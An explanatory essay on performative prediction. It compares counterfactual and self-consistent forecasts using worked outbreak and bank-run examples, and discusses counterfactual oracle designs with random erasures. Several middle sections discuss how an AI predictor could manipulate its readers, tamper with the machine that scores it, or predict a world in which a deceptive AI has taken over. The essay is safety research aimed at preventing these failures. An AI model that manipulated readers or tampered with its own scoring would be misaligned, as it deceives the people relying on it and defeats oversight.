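# Counterfactual versus self-referential forecasts: which question should a predictor answer when its answer will be read?

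## What are the two questions, and how can their answers differ?

When people will read a forecast and may act on it, a predictor can give two kinds of answer. A counterfactual forecast is the probability that the event would have if nobody read the forecast. A self-referential forecast is a probability that still holds after people have read it. The two are the same for an eclipse, because a forecast can't affect the moon's motion. They can differ widely for an epidemic, a bank run or a traffic jam, so a predictor who publishes a single number has to decide which kind it is.

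The predictor may be a person, a model or an institution. The reader is anyone who learns the forecast and may act on it. A forecast is called performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In an example from the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the road recommended as the fastest stops being the fastest once enough drivers have taken the advice.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, begin their history of the problem with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would set off activity that changed the outcome, and that this made economic forecasts invalid. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false view of a situation that leads to new behaviour which "makes the originally false conception come true". He illustrated it with an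 invented run on a bank (described in the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, 2009). *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lists names for the same problem in several fields, including reflexivity in economics, the Lucas critique in macroeconomics and Goodhart's law in policy.

### The reaction function and the two questions

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effects because nobody else reads them, from public ones, which may have many. To study public predictions, theorists use a reaction function, f. For each number q that the predictor could announce, f(q) is the event's probability once people have read q. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) take f to be the beliefs of an expert who foresees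 the effect of each possible report. These beliefs average over anything else the expert is unsure of, such as the weather.

The baseline, b, is the probability of the event if nobody reads the answer. It excludes only the influence of that answer, so it still accounts for how people react to the news, their neighbours and last year's experience, including any precautions they take.

Write A for what the predictor knows and B for the event. The counterfactual question then has the answer

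b = P(B | A, nobody reads an answer).

The self-referential question is a request for a number q that satisfies

P(B | A, do(answer = q)) = q, or in short f(q) = q.

The expression do(answer = q) means that somebody sets the answer to q from outside. A number that solves the equation is called a self-consistent answer, or a fixed point of f. The baseline is always one number, but the equation has q on both sides and may have one solution, several or none, depending on the shape of f.

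Both definitions apply to quantities such as a price or a profit as well as to probabilities. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) pose the counterfactual question by asking for the expected value of a quantity given that nobody ever sees the prediction. They propose to get this value by hiding the answer on randomly chosen occasions and scoring it only then.

The word "counterfactual" has a second use in this literature that can mislead readers. Fornasiere and colleagues apply it to questions of the form "what would the probability be if you were to answer q?", asked for many values of q. The answers to these hypothetical-report questions are points on the reaction function, not the baseline.

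### An outbreak warning and a bank failure

Two small examples show how far the answers can diverge. The numbers are invented for illustration.

A health agency wants to know how likely a city is to have a large outbreak of an infectious disease this winter. If nobody reads a forecast, the probability is 0.8, which is the counterfactual answer. People who read a forecast take precautions, and they take more when the forecast is higher, so announcing a forecast q makes the probability f(q) = 0.8 − 0.6q. If the agency announces 0.8, the probability falls to 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.32.

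Announcing 0.32 instead would also be wrong. Readers of the lower forecast take fewer precautions, and the probability comes out at 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.608, so 0.32 answers neither question. A forecast q that stays true once announced must satisfy q = 0.8 − 0.6q, which gives q = 0.5. If the agency announces 0.5, readers take just enough precautions to bring the probability from 0.8 down to 0.5.

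The second event is the failure of a bank within the month, which has a baseline probability of 0.05. Depositors who read a forecast withdraw money, and more of them do so when the forecast is higher. Withdrawals weaken the bank, so the probability of failure after a forecast q is announced is f(q) = 0.05 + 0.6q. The counterfactual answer is 0.05, but announcing it raises the probability of failure to 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. The self-consistent answer solves q = 0.05 + 0.6q, which gives q = 0.125.

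| | Outbreak warning | Bank failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction function | f(q) = 0.8 − 0.6q | f(q) = 0.05 + 0.6q |
| Counterfactual answer (baseline) | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Probability after announcing the baseline | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Self-consistent answer | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The difference between the bank's numbers looks small in absolute terms, but it matters to anyone who has to act on them, because a one-in-eight risk is more than double a one-in-twenty risk.

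Both reaction functions are straight lines of the form f(q) = b + sq, where the slope s measures how strongly readers respond. If the predictor announces the baseline b, the resulting probability differs from it by s × b. The self-consistent answer is b/(1 − s), provided this is between 0 and 1. If s = 0, readers don't respond and the two questions have the same answer. In the outbreak, s is negative, and the self-consistent answer falls between the baseline and the probability that results from announcing it, because a lower announcement also weakens the response. In the bank case, s is positive, and the self-consistent answer is higher than both numbers because every upward correction frightens more depositors.

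The outbreak is the standard kind of self-defeating forecast and the bank failure the standard kind of self-fulfilling one, but these terms need some care when the forecast is a probability. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a forecast self-fulfilling if it causes itself to be correct and self-defeating if it causes itself to be incorrect. Their example of a self-defeating forecast is one of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policy makers to impose social distancing, which prevents many of the cases. By that definition, announcing 0.05 for the bank is self-defeating because the probability becomes 0.08, even though the announcement pushes depositors towards causing a failure. It is clearer to define the terms by direction alone, so that a reaction is self-fulfilling if f rises with q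 and self-defeating if f falls with q. Whether a particular answer is correct once people have read it is a separate question, and it is correct if f(q) = q.

Both examples also make the simplifying assumption that f(0) equals the baseline, so announcing a probability of zero has the same effect as silence. Real readers may well treat the two differently. An official zero could make a city careless and push the risk of an outbreak above 0.8, or calm depositors and bring the risk of failure below 0.05. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, separates the two by specifying a distinct reaction to the empty answer, which one can think of as a refusal to answer.

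Real reactions to a forecast don't have to be linear. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank run example, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast, and the reaction function is a curve with three self-consistent answers, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

### Why the answer counts as an intervention

An answer can be connected with the event both by changing what readers do and by revealing what the predictor knew. The self-referential question concerns only the first connection, and the notation do(answer = q), from the theory of causal models, isolates it.

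Suppose that, in the outbreak example, only the predictor has seen the city's wastewater test results, which were equally likely to be bad or good. The baseline is 0.9 after bad results and 0.7 after good ones, which averages to the 0.8 used above. The predictor always announces the baseline that fits the results, and an announcement of q lowers the risk by 0.6q in either case. An outside observer considers an announcement of 0.9.

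- *As evidence.* The observer infers that the results were bad. The probability of an outbreak is 0.9 − 0.54 = 0.36.
- *As an intervention.* Somebody typed 0.9 into the press release without looking at the results. The observer learns nothing about the water, and the probability is 0.8 − 0.54 = 0.26.

The difference of 0.10 is news about the water. The announcement did not cause it.

The problem with omitting the do-notation is easiest to see when nobody reads the announcements. The observer's probability of an outbreak is then 0.9 given the answer 0.9, and 0.7 given the answer 0.7. Both answers pass the test "the probability given this answer equals this answer", although the answer has no influence on anything. They pass only because the predictor is well calibrated, meaning that events to which it assigns 0.9 happen nine times in ten. If somebody sets the answer from outside, the observer's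 probability stays at 0.8 whatever the number is, so only 0.8 passes.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) build the distinction into their design for an AI that only predicts. They write that conditioning on data updates beliefs without changing the world, whereas releasing a prediction is an action. They therefore require that setting the answer to q should change the predictor's probabilities only for future events. A press release, for example, cannot alter waste water sampled the week before. Their consistency condition for a released prediction is the equation above that contains do(), and Boeken and colleagues define a correct forecast in the same way.

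Heitzig mostly uses the simpler notation of ordinary conditional probability, and notes when this is harmless. The two readings differ only if the predictor models the process that generates its own reports. If someone gives it a hypothetical report and asks what would follow, they coincide. In the waste-water case, the observer has to be careful about the difference, but a predictor that has already seen the bad results does not, because it learns nothing about the water from its own answer. Its reaction function is 0.9 − 0.6q, and its self-consistent answer is 0.9/1.6, or about 0.56.

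The baseline needs similar protection. If an agency withholds only its most alarming forecasts, it will be silent when outbreaks are more likely, so the frequency of outbreaks after silence will overstate the baseline. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose hiding answers at random, which avoids this bias.

### Scoring a forecast

The predictor needs an incentive to answer honestly, whichever question it is asked. The usual incentive is a scoring rule, which rewards or penalises the predictor according to its report and the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one.

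The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared error (q − y)². Here y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. (Boeken and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so that higher is better.) Take an outbreak with a true probability of 0.8 and a forecast that nobody will read. The honest report has an expected penalty of

0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16.

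A report of 0.9 would receive an average penalty of 0.17, and a report of 0.5 would receive 0.25. In general, if the true probability is p and the predictor reports q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the event's uncertainty, which the predictor can't change. The second term is zero when q = p.

This argument assumes that p stays fixed while the predictor chooses q. Boeken and colleagues trace an explicit statement of the assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who stipulated that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. Public forecasts of outbreaks and bank failures violate this assumption. If everyone reads the report of 0.8, the outbreak has a probability of 0.32, and the expected penalty for the same report rises from 0.16 to about 0.45. The general formula becomes f(q)(1 − f(q)) + (q − f(q))². The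 report now appears in both terms, so the predictor's choice of q also affects how uncertain the event is.

### What each side wants from a forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke see the counterfactual question mainly as a safeguard. They worry that a capable oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, could use its answers to manipulate people. They want it to choose each answer as if nobody would ever read it, so that it has nothing to gain from the effect on readers.

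Heitzig wants a forecast to fit the world in which the reader has read it, because people consult a predictor so that what they learn will influence them. Oesterheld and colleagues treat self-consistent answers as the standard of honesty for a related reason. If the probability after the announcement is close to the announced number, a reader can rely on that number when making decisions. But they also concede to the other side that, ideally, a predictor of superhuman ability would not think about how to influence the world at all.

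## How can a predictor be asked as if nobody will read its answer?

Asking an honest forecaster for the baseline is enough. A predictor that maximizes its score will report the baseline only if doing so scores highest. Armstrong and O'Rourke arrange this by hiding answers at random, and they call each time an answer is hidden an erasure event.

### The erasure procedure

1. The operators ask about a quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
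2. The predictor records an answer q without knowing whether anyone will read it.
3. A random draw produces an erasure with a small probability ε.
4. After an erasure, no person ever sees q. An automated system waits, takes the value of F from a source fixed in advance, and gives the predictor a score S(F, q) under a proper scoring rule.
5. Without an erasure, the predictor receives zero whatever it answered. The operators switch it off, and only then do people read q.

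People therefore read nearly all the answers, and the answers they read earn the predictor nothing. Its expected reward for an answer q is

ε × E[S(F, q) | erasure] + (1 − ε) × 0.

The second term is always zero, so only the erased case affects the choice of q. In that case nobody reads q, so the distribution of F doesn't depend on q. The expected value of F after an erasure is m = E(F | erasure). As with the Brier score, the expected squared error is the variance of F, which the predictor can't change, plus the squared distance between q and m. The best report is therefore m. In the outbreak example, F is 1 if there is an outbreak and 0 if there isn't, so the best report is the baseline of 0.8. The size of ε doesn't affect the best report, but a predictor that learns from experience will learn more slowly if erasures are rare.

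The same result holds for other proper scoring rules. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the family S(F, q) = g(q) + (F − q)g′(q), where g is any smooth function whose graph curves upwards. The expected score is g(q) + (m − q)g′(q), which is the height at m of the tangent to the graph at q. Because the graph curves upwards, it lies above each tangent except where they touch, so the expected score is highest when q = m.

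With this family, the operators can also ask which of several outcomes is most likely. The predictor names an outcome and gives a probability for it, and F is 1 if that outcome occurs. If g is increasing, an honest probability p scores g(p) on average, so the predictor does best by naming the most likely outcome and reporting its probability honestly.

The main restriction is that somebody must be able to settle the question after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors still test the treatment after an erasure, because otherwise there is no result to score.

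### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the procedure on 26 fictional companies. Their predictor was a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, that took a company's identity and returned a profit forecast. If nobody read the forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If people read it, investors and consumers reacted, and the profit became 0.7 times (26 − i) plus 0.6 times the forecast. The network learned only from erasures, the cases in which nobody read the forecast.

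The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. For the company whose profit would be 6 if nobody read the answer, the network learns to answer 6. Once people have read that answer, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The paper doesn't give the self-consistent answer, but it follows from the same rule. Solving q = 4.2 + 0.6q gives q = 10.5.

More training can't close this gap, because even a perfectly trained network is wrong about each published profit by 0.3 times the unread profit. If all the companies come up equally often, the rule implies that the mean squared error on published answers settles at about 19.

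The experiment illustrates what the counterfactual question means, but it is a weak test of safety. The network was tiny and had no information about its readers, so it could hardly have learned to steer them even if training had rewarded it for doing so.

### Later versions

A reward-maximising predictor is an awkward starting point for a system meant only to answer questions. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether a plain sequence predictor, which only forecasts the next item in a series, could take its place. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that it could. The predictor receives a history of observations, to which an extra symbol, e, is added after an erasure. Its task is to give the best forecast for a history that ends in e, whether or not an erasure takes place. If no information leaks out, the next observation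 after e doesn't depend on the forecast. Comparing this forecast with the one the system gives without the e also shows how much readers' reactions matter.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, translated the design into the ordinary terms of machine learning. In supervised learning, a system makes predictions, compares them with correct labels and adjusts itself to reduce the error. An erasure then just means that the operators have picked this case for training. Dai adds three requirements:

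- The labels must come about without any influence from the predictor, although people may look at the question.
- Training must continue while the system is in use.
- The choice of training cases must be random.

Christiano explained the last of these in an earlier essay, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The usual practice is to collect data, train a system and then use it on cases that may differ from that data. Christiano instead proposes selecting training cases from live use after the system has answered them. If the system can't predict which cases will be selected, it can't treat them differently from the rest, so good behaviour in training carries over to use. He considers this more than most applications need, but useful for checking whether a robust solution exists at all.

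An agency that makes one forecast a week and actually erases one in a hundred would get a scored answer only about once every two years, and each time it would have to do without a forecast. Several proposals therefore use hypothetical erasures instead. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the predictor chooses the answer that would score best in a model of the world where people always see a blank screen. But its records of the real world contain no blank screens. The paper interprets Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures as experiments that fill this gap. To get data without erasures, it also suggests using past occasions when people received the answer to an unrelated question, since they learned as little about the present question from that answer as they would have from a blank screen.

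In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider large language models that predict what would follow a given set of observations. They discuss giving such a model observations from a world in which nobody sees its output, and asking it to predict what happens there.

The simplest way is to put the assumption in the question itself, by asking how likely the event is given that somebody deletes the answer or that the answer has no effect on the world. Heitzig attributes this version to the researchers behind the Scientist AI, the project to which Bengio and colleagues' predictor belongs. The predictor has to consider the assumption possible. The probability of an event given an assumption is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the assumption. If the assumption has probability zero, this is 0/0, so the predictor could give any answer.

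Such an answer also contains no information about the effects of releasing it. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the software around the predictor separately compares the predicted risk of harm from releasing an answer with the risk from withholding it before releasing the answer. For training, Fornasiere and colleagues use hypothetical-report questions instead.

### Which world has the influence removed?

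"As if nobody will read the answer" can describe several different worlds. The table continues the outbreak example, in which the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.6q when people read a forecast of q. The additional details are invented.

| World | What happens in it | Probability of an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is deleted | The agency asks, but nobody sees the answer or notices that it is missing. | 0.80 |
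| The answer is ignored | Residents have stopped trusting the agency. They also ignore its hygiene advice, which had lowered the risk by 0.05. | 0.85 |
| The predictor refuses | The agency announces that there will be no forecast. Residents get nervous and react as they would to a forecast of 0.3. | 0.62 |
| Nobody asks | The agency doesn't order the extra vaccine that it orders whenever it asks, which had lowered the risk by 0.04. | 0.84 |
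| The predictor doesn't exist | The city consults a rival forecaster, who publishes 0.5. | 0.50 |

Every row has the same city, disease and winter, yet the answers range from 0.50 to 0.85. The baseline defined earlier belongs to the first row. A predictor that answers for another row can be perfectly accurate and still mislead a reader who has the first row in mind.

Refusal is the easiest of these to confuse with deletion. Heitzig treats the reaction to a refusal as the no-information baseline, which is reasonable if readers learn nothing from it. But a refusal also conveys information. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the symbol for "no prediction" can trigger a fallback policy, so withholding an answer can have consequences. A refusal also differs from a forecast of zero, which in the 26-company model would reduce the profit from 6 to 4.2.

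"Nobody asks" is also ambiguous. Agencies tend to ask about outbreaks when they have seen worrying signs, so a predictor that treats the absence of a question as evidence will infer a quiet winter and report a low risk. To avoid this, the question has to specify that not asking is an intervention.

Hudson and colleagues (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, examine worlds without a predictor. If only this predictor is missing, people who want an answer have a reason to build another. A world in which nobody can build one may be too different from ours to be useful. Hudson and colleagues suggest that it might still contain good research on AI alignment but wouldn't contain good policies for delaying advanced AI. It is also hard to say what such a world must exclude, since people have always made predictions, and some of those predictions have been self-fulfilling.

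They compromise by imagining that a much simpler predictor, with a fixed set of probabilities, replaces the real one. If a simple rule always announced 0.4 for the outbreak, the risk would be 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56, and the real predictor would report 0.56. This imagined world is close to the actual one because people still receive a forecast. However, the real predictor's answer depends on which rule is chosen, so it must not be able to influence that choice.

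### The case for asking this way

The main argument for the design is that it removes the predictor's incentive to influence its readers. When the operators score published answers, the predictor can improve its score by changing what people do. With erasures, the outcomes that readers influence never enter the score. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this in a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer and react in the actual world, but the reward depends only on the other copy, where nobody reads it. No path leads from the actual outcome to the reward, so the predictor has no incentive to influence the actual world or to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

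The answer still has effects. If the predictor reports 0.8, residents will take precautions and the risk will fall to 0.32. But the predictor would get the same reward if they did nothing, so it has no reason to choose 0.8 in order to prompt the precautions. This makes the method useful against manipulation, but less useful to a reader who wants to know the risk that remains.

The counterfactual question also has only one answer, so nobody has to choose among forecasts, as they would with the three self-consistent ones in Oesterheld and colleagues' bank run example. Armstrong adds that this answer is easier to understand. It is what would have happened if people hadn't seen the forecast. A self-consistent forecast can take any value, and finding it requires knowing a good deal about how the world reacts.

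Ordinary scoring works because the predictor can't affect the event once its answer is erased. The operators can also check its calibration in the usual way, as long as they use only erased answers.

All of this assumes that the automated scoring is secure. Dai thinks it is wrong or misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to call their design safe, because other dangers remain. For example, a predictor might foresee that a hostile government or AI will take control of its training data, and might give answers that suit that government or AI.

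### Asking again, and asking elsewhere

An erasure leaves people without the forecast they wanted, so the natural response is to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, and the outbreak example shows why.

Suppose that the agency erases one answer in a hundred, and that after an erasure it puts the same question to a second predictor, whose answer has the same chance of erasure. The second predictor is scored on cases in which both answers are missing, so it reports 0.8. When residents read that answer, as they usually do, the risk falls to 0.32. After an erasure of the first predictor's answer, the risk is therefore 0.32 in 99 cases out of 100 and 0.8 in the remaining one. The first predictor anticipates this, so its best report is about 0.325, which correctly predicts the risk when residents usually read the second predictor's forecast.

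The result changes again if the agency keeps asking the same predictor until it gets an answer. Residents then always end up reading some answer q, so the risk after any erasure is 0.8 − 0.6q. If the predictor gives the same answer each time, its best report satisfies q = 0.8 − 0.6q, which gives q = 0.5. This is the answer to the self-referential question, although the agency meant to ask the counterfactual one. Hudson and colleagues expect operators to keep asking in practice, perhaps by rephrasing the question so that it seems new.

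A similar problem arises when different organisations have their own predictors. Hudson and colleagues imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual predictor about semiconductor prices. Each predictor answers as if nobody will see its own forecast, but still accounts for people seeing the other one.

Suppose two health agencies in the outbreak city do the same, each erasing its answers rarely and independently of the other, and residents react to the average of the forecasts they can see. When the first agency erases its answer, residents see only the second agency's. The first predictor's best answer is therefore 0.8 minus 0.6 times the second's, and the second's best answer depends on the first's in the same way. Both conditions hold only when both answers are 0.5. If both predictors begin at 0.8 and learn from each other's published answers, they both move to 0.32, then 0.608,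 then 0.435, and gradually approach 0.5.

Both agencies publish the self-consistent answer without breaking any of Armstrong and O'Rourke's rules. For an event like the bank run, the design also loses the advantage of having one answer. Two predictors are in equilibrium if they both report 0.1 or both report 0.9, and the counterfactual question doesn't determine which of these equilibria they reach.

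The agencies could solve the problem by using one random draw to decide whether to erase both answers. An erasure would then leave residents with no forecast, and 0.8 would again be the best report for both agencies. But the arrangement would have to include every forecaster whom residents follow and whose answer depends on the others'. Two public agencies might manage this, but it is hard to imagine competing companies or traders in a market doing so.

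Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model's output can also influence people less directly. Even if nobody looks at it, other models may predict what it would have been, and people may act on those predictions. They conclude that removing one predictor's influence probably isn't enough, and that the imagined world should contain no powerful AI systems. Hudson and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, but they know of no way to train a predictor for such a world, because an operator can't randomly create one the way they can randomly hide an answer.

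### Rare worlds and untested behaviour

Once people rely on a predictor, a missing answer is unusual. Residents who receive a forecast every week may take a gap as a sign that something is wrong. The predictor will then be right to include their alarm in its answer, which will be close to what it would predict if it refused to answer. Operators can reduce the problem by erasing answers to questions that the public doesn't know about, or by making gaps so common that they no longer alarm people.

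The problem is worse if the operators only tell the model to assume the erasure. Hubinger and colleagues think people would be unlikely to ignore a powerful predictive model. If the model has to assume they did, the most likely explanation may be that a deceptive AI has already taken over, and the model's predictions would then describe that world. Hubinger and colleagues propose that people commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, so that an unlucky draw is enough to explain why they ignored it.

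This helps only if the model believes the draw was random. Suppose, with invented figures, that the number comes up once in a thousand fair draws, the model sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody rigged the generator, and a rigged generator always produces the number. Once the model assumes that the number came up, the probability of rigging rises to about 1 in 11. If the number came up in one fair draw out of ten, the probability of rigging would be only about 1 in 1,000, but people would have to ignore a tenth of the answers. Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about this approach. Real erasures are less vulnerable, because the predictor can learn from experience what happens after them.

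We also don't know how a predictor trained only on unread cases will behave when people read its answers. In historical data, none of the predictor's own forecasts affected an outcome, so a predictor that always reports what will happen and one that reports what would happen without readers both fit the data perfectly. Hudson and colleagues note that the data give no reason to expect one rather than the other.

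Random erasures during live use do separate the two. A predictor that reported the self-consistent 0.5 for the outbreak would receive an average penalty of 0.25 on erased occasions, compared with 0.16 for a report of 0.8, so training would correct it. But the scores don't show why a predictor reports 0.8. Hudson and colleagues compare this to asking someone whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person knows that the question is about a fictional world but may still choose an answer that impresses their friends. A predictor that didn't know it had readers would be safer, but operators would have to find and remove that knowledge inside the network, or censor everything in the training data from which the predictor could infer it.

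The same difficulty came up in the discussion of Dai's post. Dai first argued that the predictor couldn't cheat if a secure machine measured the distance between the predictor's answer and the outcome. Alex Turner objected that a sufficiently capable predictor might tamper with the machine, since it is a physical object. Christiano replied that the usual training method, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its error, doesn't favour tampering. But a predictor that aims for accurate answers and one that aims for a good recorded score behave identically as long as neither has a chance to tamper, so training can't distinguish them. Even a predictor that aims for accuracy might try to change the outcome to match its answer. Dai concluded that training would have to produce an odder kind of predictor, one that acts as if it had no influence on the outcome even when it does.

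Christiano's argument for random selection is still useful because it depends on the predictor's behaviour, not its motives. If a predictor can't tell which answers people will read, it has to give the same kind of answer whether or not they will read it. The operators must therefore keep the draw unpredictable and apply it to every kind of question. They will be tempted to exempt urgent questions, since erasing a warning about an epidemic or a bank failure could lead to deaths or financial losses. If they do, the predictor can recognise the questions whose answers people always read, and its scores will contain no evidence about how it answers them.

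## Why can the counterfactual answer lose relevance once it is learned?

Suppose the erasure procedure works as intended and the predictor reports the baseline of 0.8 for the outbreak. This is the correct probability of an outbreak if nobody reads the answer, but the agency publishes it and the whole city reads it. Heitzig argues that such an answer is about a situation the reader isn't in, and prefers the self-referential question for this reason.

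### The argument step by step

Heitzig's objection is only a few lines long. Its steps are:

1. The counterfactual answer is the probability of the event on the assumption that nobody learns the answer.
2. Anyone who has learned the answer knows that this assumption is false.
3. The event depends on what people believe after learning the answer.
4. The answer therefore describes a different world from the reader's.

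Heitzig adds that the assumption was false from the start, because people who ask a question know they will read the reply. This isn't quite right for the erasure procedure, in which a random draw may hide the answer. But the objection doesn't depend on this claim, because a resident who sees the number 0.8 knows the answer wasn't erased, however likely erasure was beforehand.

Only some events depend on what people believe. Even when an event does, it can have the same probability whether or not people read the forecast. The argument therefore shows only that readers can't be sure the counterfactual forecast still holds once they have read it. How far off it is depends on the reaction function, which describes how the event's probability changes in response to the forecast.

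### How large is the gap?

A simple measure is f(b) − b, the probability after people have read the baseline minus the baseline. For the outbreak this is 0.32 − 0.8 = −0.48, and for the bank it is 0.08 − 0.05 = +0.03.

The gap matters to a reader if it changes a decision. Suppose a hospital can open an extra ward for 5 million euros, and the ward saves 10 million if there is an outbreak and nothing otherwise. Opening it saves money on average if the risk of an outbreak is above 0.5. A manager who takes the published 0.8 as the current risk will open the ward. But the risk is now 0.32, so the ward saves only 3.2 million on average and costs 5 million. The bank's much smaller gap can also affect a decision. A depositor who would move her savings at any risk above 0.06 will leave them where they are when she reads 0.05, although the announcement has raised the risk to 0.08.

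The two questions can have very different answers even when the gap is small. When the reaction function is a straight line with slope s, the self-consistent answer differs from the baseline by the gap divided by 1 − s. This difference is −0.48/1.6 = −0.3 for the outbreak and 0.03/0.4 = 0.075 for the bank. If depositors were more nervous, with f(q) = 0.05 + 0.95q, announcing the baseline would raise the risk to 0.0975, a gap of less than 0.05, but the self-consistent answer would be 1. Each upward correction to the forecast would raise the risk by almost as much, so repeated corrections would push the forecast toward certain failure.

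### The answer is still true as a conditional statement

A defender of the counterfactual question can reply that the answer is as true after publication as before, because 0.8 was the predicted risk if nobody read the answer.

Epidemiologists often rely on this kind of claim. In March 2020, Imperial College London's Report 9 projected how far demand for intensive care in Britain would exceed the number of beds without stricter measures. The government changed its policy at once, and critics later called the model too pessimistic because its numbers hadn't come true. The philosophers van Basshuysen, White and colleagues answer these critics in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (2021) by separating predictions, which are about the actual future, from projections, which are about what would happen under stated assumptions. By changing policy, the model helped determine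 which of its projections came closest to events, but that didn't make the other projections wrong.

This reply answers the objection that the baseline is an error, but Heitzig's objection is that the hospital manager needs to know the risk the city faces now that the forecast has been read. The baseline is true, but it only gives her the risk the city would have faced if no one had read it.

The baseline is the right number for some other decisions. An agency deciding whether to publish a forecast needs to compare the risk with and without publication, and the baseline is the risk without it. After publishing, the agency can use the same comparison, 0.8 − 0.32, to calculate how much risk its warning removed. Both uses also require f(0.8), which the counterfactual answer doesn't contain.

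### Can readers correct the answer themselves?

A reader who knows the reaction function can calculate the present risk from the baseline. The hospital manager reads 0.8, works out that the risk is now 0.32 and keeps the ward closed. Her calculation is right as long as she doesn't share it, because one hospital's private estimate doesn't change how residents behave.

The forecast of 0.32 stops being right if she publishes it. Residents who read it relax, and the risk becomes 0.608. Further corrections move the forecast towards 0.5, along the same path as the two agencies' forecasts. Each correction lands on the other side of 0.5, at 0.6 times the previous distance, so seven are needed to come within 0.01. The forecasts converge only because residents react moderately. If they reacted twice as strongly, the risk after an announcement of q would be 0.8 − 1.2q, or zero where that is negative.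 Announcing 0.8 would then bring the risk down to 0, and announcing 0 would send it back up to 0.8. The corrections would alternate between these two numbers forever, although a self-consistent answer exists at about 0.36.

An agency that publicly corrects its forecast also has to stop at some point, and the counterfactual question doesn't determine when. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, note that the number of snapshots people receive before they act has an arbitrary influence on the outcome. In the outbreak example, the city's risk is 0.32 if the agency publishes only the baseline, and 0.608 if it also publishes one correction and residents act on that.

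In practice, readers seldom know f. A manager who thinks residents respond half as strongly as they actually do will correct 0.8 to 0.56 and open a ward she doesn't need. A predictor good enough to estimate the baseline may well predict residents' reactions better than she can, so leaving the correction to her leaves that ability unused.

Heitzig's own proposal keeps the baseline as part of the answer. If the reaction rises with the forecast, as it does for the bank, the predictor reports a range. This range runs from the baseline to the self-consistent answer that someone would reach by starting at the baseline and asking repeatedly. For the bank, it would be 0.05 to 0.125, provided that people's reaction to a range stays within their reactions to the single numbers in it.

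### Unread does not mean that nobody acts

Some readers do want a forecast that assumes no response at all. A mayor who has to justify closing the schools, for example, may ask what would happen if the city did nothing. The counterfactual forecast doesn't answer her question, because it leaves out only the response to the forecast itself. Even if nobody read the forecast, people would still see their neighbours fall ill, read about other cities and stay at home.

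Covid-19 showed that this kind of response can be large. Van Basshuysen and colleagues cite evidence that people in many places reduced their contacts before any social distancing policy began. They also cite Joseph Friedman and colleagues, whose evaluation of mortality models found that reference forecasts tend to overestimate transmission because governments and individuals change their behaviour as an epidemic gets worse.

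To use invented figures, the risk could be 0.95 if nobody took any precautions, 0.88 if residents acted on what they saw but the city government did nothing, and 0.8 if nobody read the forecast and the government took the steps it usually takes in a bad winter. If the mayor treats the baseline, 0.8, as the risk of doing nothing, she underestimates that risk, because the baseline already includes the effect of her administration's usual work.

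She would do better to ask for the risk if the city takes no measures, which is one of a set of forecasts, one for each possible action. The counterfactual question removes only the effect of reading the answer, so it is a poor substitute for a question about some other cause.

### When does the baseline remain a good guide?

The baseline stays relevant if the event doesn't respond to what people believe. Eclipses don't, but fewer events are like this than it seems. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, imagines a physicist who correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the forecast, invents a way to deflect the asteroid and saves the planet. Even a physical event like the motion of an asteroid can respond to a forecast if someone who reads it could affect the event, including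 by means that nobody has thought of yet.

The baseline is also nearly right if readers could affect the event but this forecast has little influence on them. Van Basshuysen's *Performative Power in Science* notes that a prediction of a bank failure has low performative power if few people hear of it and few of those believe it. If only one depositor in a hundred reads and believes the forecast, and the reaction shrinks in proportion, then f(q) = 0.05 + 0.006q. Announcing 0.05 then raises the risk only to 0.0503.

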